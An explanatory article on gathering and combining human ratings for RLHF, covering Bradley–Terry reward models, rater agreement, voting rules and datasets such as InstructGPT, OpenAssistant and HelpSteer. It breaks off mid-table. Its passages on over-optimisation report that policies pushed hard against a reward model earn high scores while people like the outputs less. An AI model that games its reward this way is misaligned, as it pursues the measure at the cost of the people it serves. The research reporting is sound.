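# Collecting and Combining Human Ratings of AI Outputs: Aggregation, Prioritisation and Consensus among Raters

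## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of what the models write. A developer samples responses from a model, pays people to say which are better, and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they favour. The method suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as clarity or tone. The people who judge the responses are raters, also called annotators, labelers or evaluators.

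Raters often disagree. In two early OpenAI studies, two raters comparing the same pair of responses chose the same one slightly less than three-quarters of the time. Developers can respond by hiring raters more carefully, having several people rate each item, discarding items on which they disagree, or asking raters for their reasons. Each of these steps costs money, and developers can only tell whether it produces a better model by measuring the results.

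### From a judgment to a trained model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the procedure into four steps. Counting the sampling of responses separately gives five:

1. The developer samples two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. Raters judge them. They either score each response on a fixed scale or compare responses and say which is better.
3. If several raters judged the same item, an aggregation rule turns their answers into one label. The simplest rule is to take the most common answer, the majority label.
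4. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, its estimate of how much raters would like the response.
5. The developer trains the language model to produce responses that get high numbers.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they need the same human data. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone now trains on comparisons, reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps the ratings separately.

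The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to responses A and B. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. To fit the model, the developer minimises a loss, which for each comparison is

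loss = −log P(the response that the rater chose)

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31 (with natural logarithms), and the training step widens the gap a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and the step narrows the gap. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model had given to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The unexpected choice therefore changes the scores almost three times as much as the expected one, even if the rater misclicked.

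If 73 out of 100 raters who face much the same choice pick A, the average loss is lowest when the reward model scores A almost exactly 1 point higher than B. The model therefore averages to some extent across similar items, even when only one person has judged each of them, which gives some protection against individual raters' errors. This matters when deciding whether to pay for second and third opinions.

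In the last step the developer usually applies a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which in both OpenAI studies was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The quantity that the algorithm maximises is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R = r(response) − β × log(probability of the response under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

The penalty, whose weight is β, keeps the new model close to the one it started from. If the penalty is too weak, training leads the model to responses unlike any that raters judged, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. OpenAI's researchers tested this by optimising against one reward model to different degrees. A little optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

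### Two OpenAI studies

That experiment comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who applied the whole procedure to one narrow task, summarising Reddit forum posts. They recruited raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. Before comparing two summaries, a rater wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The rater then marked a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident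 that the other was. The public dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

Most of those comparisons went to a single rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the team could check raters against one another. In the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other only about as often, 73% of the time on one subset of the data, though this rose to about 95% for comparisons they had discussed. Discussion therefore seems to have resolved some of the disagreement, either because one person had missed something or because one gave way.

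Where enough raters had judged the same comparison, Stiennon and colleagues tried taking the most common answer of three, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. These figures measure the labels, not the reward model. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, to get as many labels as possible. Low-confidence judgments were less useful than high-confidence ones for training the reward model, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing raters with poor agreement did not help.

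People preferred summaries from the trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried the method over to general requests, most of them prompts that customers had typed into an OpenAI testing page. The result was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened candidates on four things:

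- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive;
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of responses;
- the quality of the candidates' own answers to delicate prompts;
- the topics and cultural groups for which candidates felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for 75% on both agreement tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly.

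The team collected more comparisons per task by asking a rater to rank between four and nine responses at once. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so about 33,000 prompts yielded several times that number of comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fit the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Training on all pairs from one prompt together, and averaging the loss over them, solved the problem.

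For InstructGPT too, a single contractor labelled most comparisons because of cost. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues do not present this as a trial of screening, and the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result gives some reason to doubt that agreement measures how good raters are. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did, which suggests that the model had mostly not just learned the preferences of the 40 contractors who trained it. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of unfamiliar raters with 69.6%. The best-known result is that raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter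 GPT-3.

By 2025 and 2026, such comparisons were one of several sources of training signal. Lambert describes rewards that a program can verify (such as for a correct answer in mathematics), preference pairs that developers generate automatically, and a data industry that has grown more complex with the addition of training environments. According to *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

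### What an agreement figure means

Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. With three or more raters, researchers usually take the average over all pairs. The figure is easy to read and easy to misread, since two people who answer at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

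A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case from medicine, in which two obstetricians, A and C, each classify the same 20 recordings of fetal heart rate:

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
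| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

A and C agree on 6 + 11 = 17 of 20 recordings, or 85%. A calls 30% of recordings abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. If each assigned labels at random at these rates, both would say "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and both would say "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

When raters compare two responses and each picks the first about half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The OpenAI raters' 73% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.46. Correcting for chance matters most for rare labels. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of responses as harmful will agree on 90.5% of all responses (0.95² + 0.05²), but their kappa will be zero.

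### Why three raters look attractive

Suppose that one of two responses really is better, that every rater spots it with the same probability p, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 73% of the time, p comes out at about 0.84. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

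p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.59 + 0.34 = 0.93

Taking the majority label from three independent raters instead of relying on one lowers the share of wrong labels from 16% to 7%. Five raters would lower it to about 3%. The principle goes back to Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided they judge independently and each is right more than half the time.

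The Reddit summaries are consistent with this, even though voting added only five points there, because the test measured agreement with researchers, who also make mistakes. If a single rater agrees with a researcher 72% of the time and the two are equally reliable, each is right 83% of the time. A majority of three raters is then right 92% of the time and should match the researcher in about 78% of cases, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues found.

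The good fit does not show that raters err independently. Suppose everyone, researchers included, makes the same mistake on a tenth of the comparisons and errs independently on the rest. With the same starting agreement of 72%, this model predicts that a majority of three will match a researcher 77% of the time, which fits at least as well. But under this model a single rater is right only 73% of the time and a majority of three 81%. Because people who share a mistake agree about it, agreement figures cannot distinguish the two situations.

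In practice, raters may make the same mistakes. An earlier OpenAI project on summarisation found that its raters favoured summaries that copied from the source text, while its researchers often thought those summaries poor. Raters may also favour longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, other raters preferred the edited version 84% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. Instructions can also bias all raters in the same direction. InstructGPT tended to hedge when answering simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, in which case adding raters with the same instructions would not have helped.

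On questions of taste, there may be no right answer for the majority to find. Suppose that for every pair of responses 84% of people prefer one and 16% prefer the other, and that nobody is mistaken. Two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time, as in the calculation above. A majority vote of three raters will again return the more popular answer 93% of the time, but it now removes a minority's preference. Over many items, single raters would have recorded that preference in its true proportion of 16%, while majority labels reduce it to 7%.

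Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The exact fraction is uncertain because separating error from taste takes judgment, but the estimate would have to be far off for error to be the main cause.

Whether a vote makes sense depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about a fact or a community's views, or have authority to decide as representatives of a wider public. The summarisation study used raters in the first role. It aimed for summaries that were good "according to our judgments", so the designers' judgment defined the right answer, and it was reasonable to treat disagreement as noise. The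 same holds for questions of fact. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, however, disagreement is part of the result, and high agreement is no longer a sign of quality. If raters have authority, majority rule may still be fair, but it needs a moral rather than a statistical justification. Ouyang and colleagues make the related point that when a text mainly affects a minority group, a developer may want to give that group's raters more weight.

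### Four decisions

A developer who sets up a rating project has to decide what to ask, which items to send to raters, how many raters to use for each, and how to combine their answers.

A project has to choose the form of the answer as well as the question. InstructGPT's raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about matters such as violent content, and then ranked the whole set. A project can also ask how much better the preferred response is, ask for a written justification, or turn people's views into a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring. The wording of the instructions matters too. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models.

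The value of another rating depends on the item. On the summarisation task, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, compared with 80% on the easiest. Sending every item to three people collects as many ratings for each easy pair as for each hard one.

On a fixed budget, using more raters per comparison means collecting fewer comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend holds, a developer who moves from one rater per comparison to three, and so collects a third as many comparisons, loses about 1.7 points. The extra raters are worthwhile only if the cleaner labels raise accuracy by more than that.

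Projects can combine raters' answers by taking the majority label, averaging scores, applying a voting rule to whole rankings, or keeping the share of raters who chose each answer as a soft label. Some also give more weight to raters who appear more reliable, or drop items on which raters disagree. When each item has only one rater, there is nothing to combine, and any averaging happens in the reward model.

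## OpenAssistant: combining volunteers' rankings with a voting rule

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to create a free, public dataset for training chatbots. Several volunteers ranked the same replies, whereas a single paid rater judged most comparisons in OpenAI's two studies. OpenAssistant merged the volunteers' rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs, because its organisers thought people's preferences vary too much to rely on any one person's ranking.

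### How the volunteers built the dataset

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part through a website. They built conversation trees. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others wrote alternative replies as the assistant, and others continued each branch as the user. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message therefore reads as one conversation. The website divided the work into single tasks, so even someone who completed only one contributed something usable. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that a lottery decided which prompts would grow into trees.

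Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues list, three people reviewed each opening prompt and each reply. A message could receive at most two replies, and a tree was meant to reach nine messages. The team changed these settings during the project.

Reviewers marked spam and breaches of the guidelines, such as hate speech or personal information. They could also score a message from 1 to 5 on measures such as creativity, politeness and overall quality. In a separate task, volunteers dragged the replies to a message into order of preference. Under the guidelines, they were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, ignore length and their own beliefs, and rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above a wrong one.

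The website automatically removed messages that several users had flagged as spam, and human moderators checked other reports. Volunteers earned points for their work, and more if others ranked their replies highly. A "Trollboard" listed the users with the most negative labels and reports, which helped moderators decide whom to check first. Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. Moderators banned those they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", though Kilcher and colleagues accept that some ChatGPT text remains.

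The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Of its 66,497 trees, 10,968 are complete, and most of the others are single prompts still waiting in the lottery. A small number of enthusiasts contributed a large share of the material. Among 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

### Merging rankings that conflict

The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed ranked pairs in 1987. OpenAssistant used a variant that works as follows:

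1. For each pair of replies, count how many raters placed each one above the other.
2. Sort the pairs by the number of votes for the winner, largest first.
3. Go down the list and lock in each result, but skip any result that would complete a cycle with those already locked in.
4. Read the final order from the locked results.

Suppose nine raters rank three replies. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Six of the nine then prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Ranked pairs considers the largest majority first, so it locks in B over C and then A over B. It skips C over A, the smallest majority, because including it would complete the cycle, and returns the ranking A, B, C.

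A Condorcet winner is a reply that beats every other reply in head-to-head votes. There is none here, because each reply loses once. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if there is no Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, there must be a cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, ranked pairs puts it first. A reply that never loses cannot be part of a cycle, so the rule locks in all its wins.

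The voting rule probably made little difference in OpenAssistant. With two replies to a message, ranked pairs amounts to a majority vote. Even if three raters ranked three replies at random, a cycle would arise only one time in 18, and raters who agree more than they would by chance would produce fewer cycles.

### Pooling the comparisons

A developer can also skip the merging step and fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to all the raters' comparisons together. This too amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. It ranks replies by their total wins across all raters and pairs. In the example, A beats B 6 times and C 4 times, B beats A 3 times and C 7 times, and C beats A 5 times and B 2 times. A and B therefore tie with 10 wins each, ahead of C with 7.

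A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same tie. The loss is lowest when each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has the same number of comparisons and the model can give each reply any score, replies with more wins must have higher scores, and replies with equal wins must have equal scores. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. Here the fit puts A and B level, about 0.45 points above C:

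| Result | Raters in favour | Ranked pairs | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 of 9 (78%) | locks in first | 61% |
| A over B | 6 of 9 (67%) | locks in second | 50% |
| C over A | 5 of 9 (56%) | skips | 39% |

The fitted model treats A and B as equally good, although two-thirds of the raters preferred A.

A pooled fit can also reverse a majority even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of most people and the Condorcet winner. But red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2 (their Borda counts), so a reward model trained on these comparisons will favour red. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives a 58% chance that a person prefers red to blue, although 60% of the group prefer blue.

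Adding green changes the winner from blue to red, although all five people prefer red to green. Without green, blue wins 3–2. With green, red gains five more wins and blue only three. A reward model's ranking of two good responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding near-copies of a response can change the winner in the same way, and that people who know the rule could exploit it through how they label.

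Red is still a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over ones that a bare majority puts first, and this may be what the developer wants for a chatbot that serves everyone. But the developer should know that fitting the model in the usual way means adopting this preference.

### When even unanimous preferences lose

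Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, or conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one response to another, it must get the higher score.
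- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the scores must reproduce that ranking.

They argue that axioms are the right test when raters disagree because they hold different values, not because some of them are mistaken.

The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, but a real reward model cannot give each response an independent score. It must calculate scores from features of the text so that it can score responses nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate both axioms.

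In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the counterexample, which needs only two features, called detail and warmth here. Zero means an average amount of a feature. Response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 of each, and C has 0 of each. Most raters value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The others dislike detail and do not care about warmth, so they rank the responses C, B, A.

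Because the two groups' rankings are exact opposites, the best fit gives A, B and C evenly spaced scores. Detail alone produces even spacing (2, 1, 0), so the fit puts all its weight on detail and none on warmth. We then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of C has very slightly less detail than C and slightly more warmth, enough to outweigh the lost detail for the larger group. Both groups prefer the copy to C, but the reward model scores responses only on detail, so it gives the copy a lower score. This mistake barely increases the loss, because the two responses are so similar that their scores are almost equal whichever is higher.

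Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model does not guarantee Pareto optimality, which can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its weights. For linear models, they recover Pareto optimality by controlling the data so that the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under these idealised conditions.

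These proofs show that violations can happen, but not how common they are in large reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy also acknowledge that large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. They consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) fitted linear reward models with a method that penalises violations of unanimous and majority preferences. On one real dataset with individual raters' labels, their model committed 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. This is some evidence that an ordinary fit overrules such preferences in practice, and that a different fitting method can prevent only some of these violations.

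### Taking the majority first

Xiao and colleagues ask why training on human feedback works so well if it breaks these axioms. Part of their answer is that developers usually pay for only one judgment per comparison. When one rater judges each pair of responses, every result is 1–0, and a response's Borda count is the number of other responses it beat. If there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beat all the others, it has the most wins and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues prove that in this setting the fit satisfies both this property, called Condorcet consistency, and pairwise majority consistency.

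However, the "majority" on each pair is now one person's answer. Suppose that, in the colour example, a developer picks a member of the group at random for each pair and asks which colour they prefer. Blue beats both other colours only 36% of the time, and red does so 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the answers form a cycle. The theorem guarantees that the reward model respects the recorded answers, but those answers are a poor guide to what most of the group prefers.

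For comparisons with several raters, Xiao and colleagues propose first taking the majority vote on each pair, then fitting the reward model to the results. The fitted model ranks responses by how many others they beat in these votes, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats two others, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. This method satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

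The guarantee requires every rater to rank all the responses, so the developer has to pay for several judgments of every pair. It also requires a reward model that is free to give each response any score, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out. Ge and colleagues had already shown that with linear scores, taking the majority first secures pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, which no linear rule based only on majority results can secure. Their alternative builds the final ranking one place at a time. It considers the responses with the most majority wins first, and accepts one only if a linear model can put it in that place without contradicting a unanimous preference.

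Taking the majority first also discards the size of each majority, so a 5–4 vote counts as much as a 9–0 vote. The nine raters' majorities form a cycle, so each reply has one majority win and all three get the same score. Ranked pairs uses the margins to break the cycle and returns the order A, B, C.

OpenAssistant's procedure closely resembles this proposal because it fixes the order of the replies to each message before training the reward model. If the majority preferences form no cycle, the merged ranking agrees with all of them. But the reward model must still fit thousands of these rankings at once with a limited set of features, so the problem Ge and colleagues identified remains.

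### How the reward models fared

Kilcher and colleagues trained reward models on the merged rankings and used them for reinforcement learning, with uneven gains. In a contest judged by other language models, a model based on Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA was rated 979 when trained only to imitate the volunteers' replies and 1068 after reinforcement learning. But its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and its score on a set of general tests from OpenAI barely changed.

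Kilcher and colleagues suspect that at least part of the gap between their results and OpenAI's comes from what the volunteers ranked. InstructGPT's raters compared responses written by the model in training, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers. OpenAssistant's reward model then had to score a kind of text it had not been trained on. The team did not compare reward models trained on merged rankings with ones trained on single rankings, so the experiments don't show whether the voting rule helped.

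In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) later used the OpenAssistant data to train a reward model based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. It was right 79.1% of the time. The same base model reached 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and 88.8% when trained on NVIDIA's own HelpSteer2 dataset. The OpenAssistant and HelpSteer2 versions both scored 91.3% on ordinary chat, but on harder chat comparisons the OpenAssistant version scored 59.2% and the HelpSteer2 version 80.3%. The datasets differ in many ways, including who wrote the responses and what raters had to record, so the results don't isolate the effect of how each project combined its ratings.

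An eye-tracking experiment provides a more direct check on the labels. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) selected 360 English prompts from OpenAssistant and, for each, the two replies furthest apart in the merged ranking. Twenty-four people then chose between the two replies, following a simplified version of the original guidelines. Their choices matched the OpenAssistant order in only 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Across groups of three readers, the figure ranged from 42% to 70%.

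A majority of three independent raters who are each right 84% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, should match a new reader of the same accuracy in 79% of cases. If the merged labels matched such readers in only 58% of cases, they would be right about 62% of the time, which is what a majority of three achieves when each rater is right 58% of the time. Voting then adds only four percentage points to a single rater's accuracy, compared with nine for the more accurate raters. The calculation assumes that one reply really was better, but the two groups may have had different tastes. The experiment was also small and used only replies that fitted on its screen.

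In either case, a better voting rule would not have helped. Ranked pairs only resolves conflicts between rankings. If raters guess, the result is a combination of guesses, and a mistake that all raters share goes uncorrected because their rankings don't conflict on that point.

Wrong labels also do more harm the harder a developer optimises against the reward model. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), researchers trained reward models on the judgments of simulated raters, in some cases after flipping up to 35% of the labels. They then generated many responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Without added label noise, quality kept rising as they generated more responses. Label noise caused most of the over-optimisation, in which higher scores stop meaning better responses.

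## NVIDIA's HelpSteer: several raters, filtered scores and written justifications

OpenAssistant counted every volunteer's ranking, however unusual. For its HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA instead pays several people to judge each item, discards the judgments that differ most from the others, and drops items on which the remaining raters still disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also published the reasons raters wrote for their choices. Because the same raters had scored, compared and commented on the same responses, the team could train a separate reward model on each kind of judgment and see which worked best.

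### What the raters did

The data company Scale AI recruited the raters. Each task consisted of a prompt and two responses, and three to five people worked on it independently. Each rater took three steps:

1. Score each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
2. Choose a preference strength: −3, −2 or −1 if the first response was much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 or 3 for the second.
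3. Write a justification for the choice.

Raters could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equal. The team wanted them to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Under the guidelines, raters were to consider first whether a response followed the instructions, then whether it was correct, and only then its formatting and clarity. If two responses seemed tied, raters were to rate the shorter one slightly better.

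In the final labels, the second response won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Raters may have been swayed by what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

### From several scores to one label

Wang and colleagues combine the preference scores for a task by averaging the three closest together and rounding to the nearest whole number. They drop the task if those three scores span more than two points or the rounded average is zero.

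Suppose four raters give −1, 1, 2 and 2. The closest three scores are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to a label of 2, meaning the second response is better. Averaging all four scores would have given 1, or "slightly better", so dropping the dissenting score makes the preference look stronger.

In an example from the team, four raters give scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, which is too wide a spread, so the team discards the task. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 are close enough to pass this first test, but their average of −0.33 rounds to zero, so the team discards that task too.

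The spread rule removed 10% of tasks, and 22% of the rest had an overall score of zero. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

The spread rule is less strict when a task has more raters, because three of them are more likely to agree. With five raters and no option to call a tie, at least three must favour the same response, and their scores can differ by at most two points, so the rule can never remove a task with five valid scores. If the scores are −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3, the procedure keeps 1, 2 and 3 and labels the second response "better", although two of the five raters thought the first was much better.

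### Agreement measured after removing disagreement

The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises disagreements more heavily the further apart the two scores are. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after the team trimmed outliers and dropped tasks with a wide spread of scores, and to 0.878 after it also dropped the zeros.

The procedure would raise kappa even if the raters had no idea what they were doing, although Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of reliable data. If three people judged each task and picked one of the six scores at random, raw kappa would be zero. A quarter of the tasks would pass both filters, the ones where all three people happened to favour the same response. The labels on these tasks would still be random, but their kappa would be 0.86, or 0.77 if −1 and 1 count as neighbouring scores because the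 scale has no zero.

The raw figure of 0.489 is better evidence than the filtered one that the raters agreed on which responses were good. The filters may have removed many mistakes, since a careless rater is likely to disagree with careful ones. But they also remove the score of a careful rater who noticed an error that the others missed, which raises kappa just as much.

The team tested the filters more directly by training reward models with and without them, using its best set-up, and evaluating the models on RewardBench. With both filters, the model scored 93.7. Putting back the tasks with a wide spread of ratings lowered the score to 92.7, and then averaging all the raters' scores as well, instead of only the closest three, lowered it to 92.3.

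This is evidence that dropping contested tasks improved the training signal, at least for this test. The evidence for trimming outliers is weaker, because the 0.4-point difference is no larger than the effect of removing the 42 prompts whose wording overlapped with RewardBench, which lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3. For each set-up, the team also reported the best RewardBench score from several learning rates and saved versions of the model, so small differences may be luck. Every RewardBench task has one response that counts as correct, which suits a dataset that leaves out contested cases. The result might differ for questions of taste, where a developer could instead keep the split between raters as a soft label.

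### Two ways to use preference strength

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strongly raters preferred a response. Write d for the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other, and m for the preference strength, from 1 to 3. The team compared three losses, where σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

- ordinary loss = −log σ(d)
- margin loss = −log σ(d − m)
- scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

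The margin loss, which Meta had used for its Llama 2 models, demands a wider gap between scores when raters had a stronger preference. The scaled loss, which the team introduced, has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the training data three times. The table gives the loss for several score gaps:

| Model's score gap (d) | Raters' strength (m) | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
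| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the model picks the right response, but by too small a margin. The margin loss penalises this more than the ordinary loss penalises the outright mistake in the fourth row. The scaled loss penalises correct answers less than the margin loss does, and it penalises the worst mistake, in the last row, more than either of the other losses. It also gives less weight to slight preferences, which raters are more likely to get wrong.

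### Ratings, comparisons and justifications on the same data

All the models in the next table started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and learned from judgments of the same collection of prompts and responses:

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five scales | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
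| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |
| Choice only, as written text | 90.0 |
| Justification followed by choice | 88.1 |

Models trained on ratings and models trained on comparisons did about equally well, provided the comparisons included preference strength. Their training tasks did not match exactly, because the filters had removed tasks without a clear winner from the comparison data but not from the ratings data.

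Using both kinds of judgment worked better than using either alone. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and a second round of training on the raters' own comparisons raised this to 93.7. When the team instead used comparisons derived from the helpfulness ratings for the second round, the score was 92.9, so the gain did not come just from extra training. One likely reason is that a five-point scale produces many ties. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a winner after the team combined the raters' preferences.

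The last gain, to 94.1, came from a method that needs no new data. It extends the second round's change in the model's weights further in the same direction, by a factor the team found by trial.

The reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the best result among more than 140 reward models on the leaderboard on October 1, 2024. The team then used it to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which another AI model judges the responses. Part of that gain depended on the training algorithm. The team reached 85.0 with REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO, the algorithm from OpenAI's studies. With PPO, the same reward model raised the score only to 58.6.

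### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that scores and choices disagree about 60% of the time, so which one a developer asks for may matter more than the results above might suggest.

The researchers used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca, a small early chatbot. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk either scored single responses from 1 to 7 or compared two responses, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three. They then converted the scores into choices by treating the higher-scoring response as the preferred one and equal scores as a tie.

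| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
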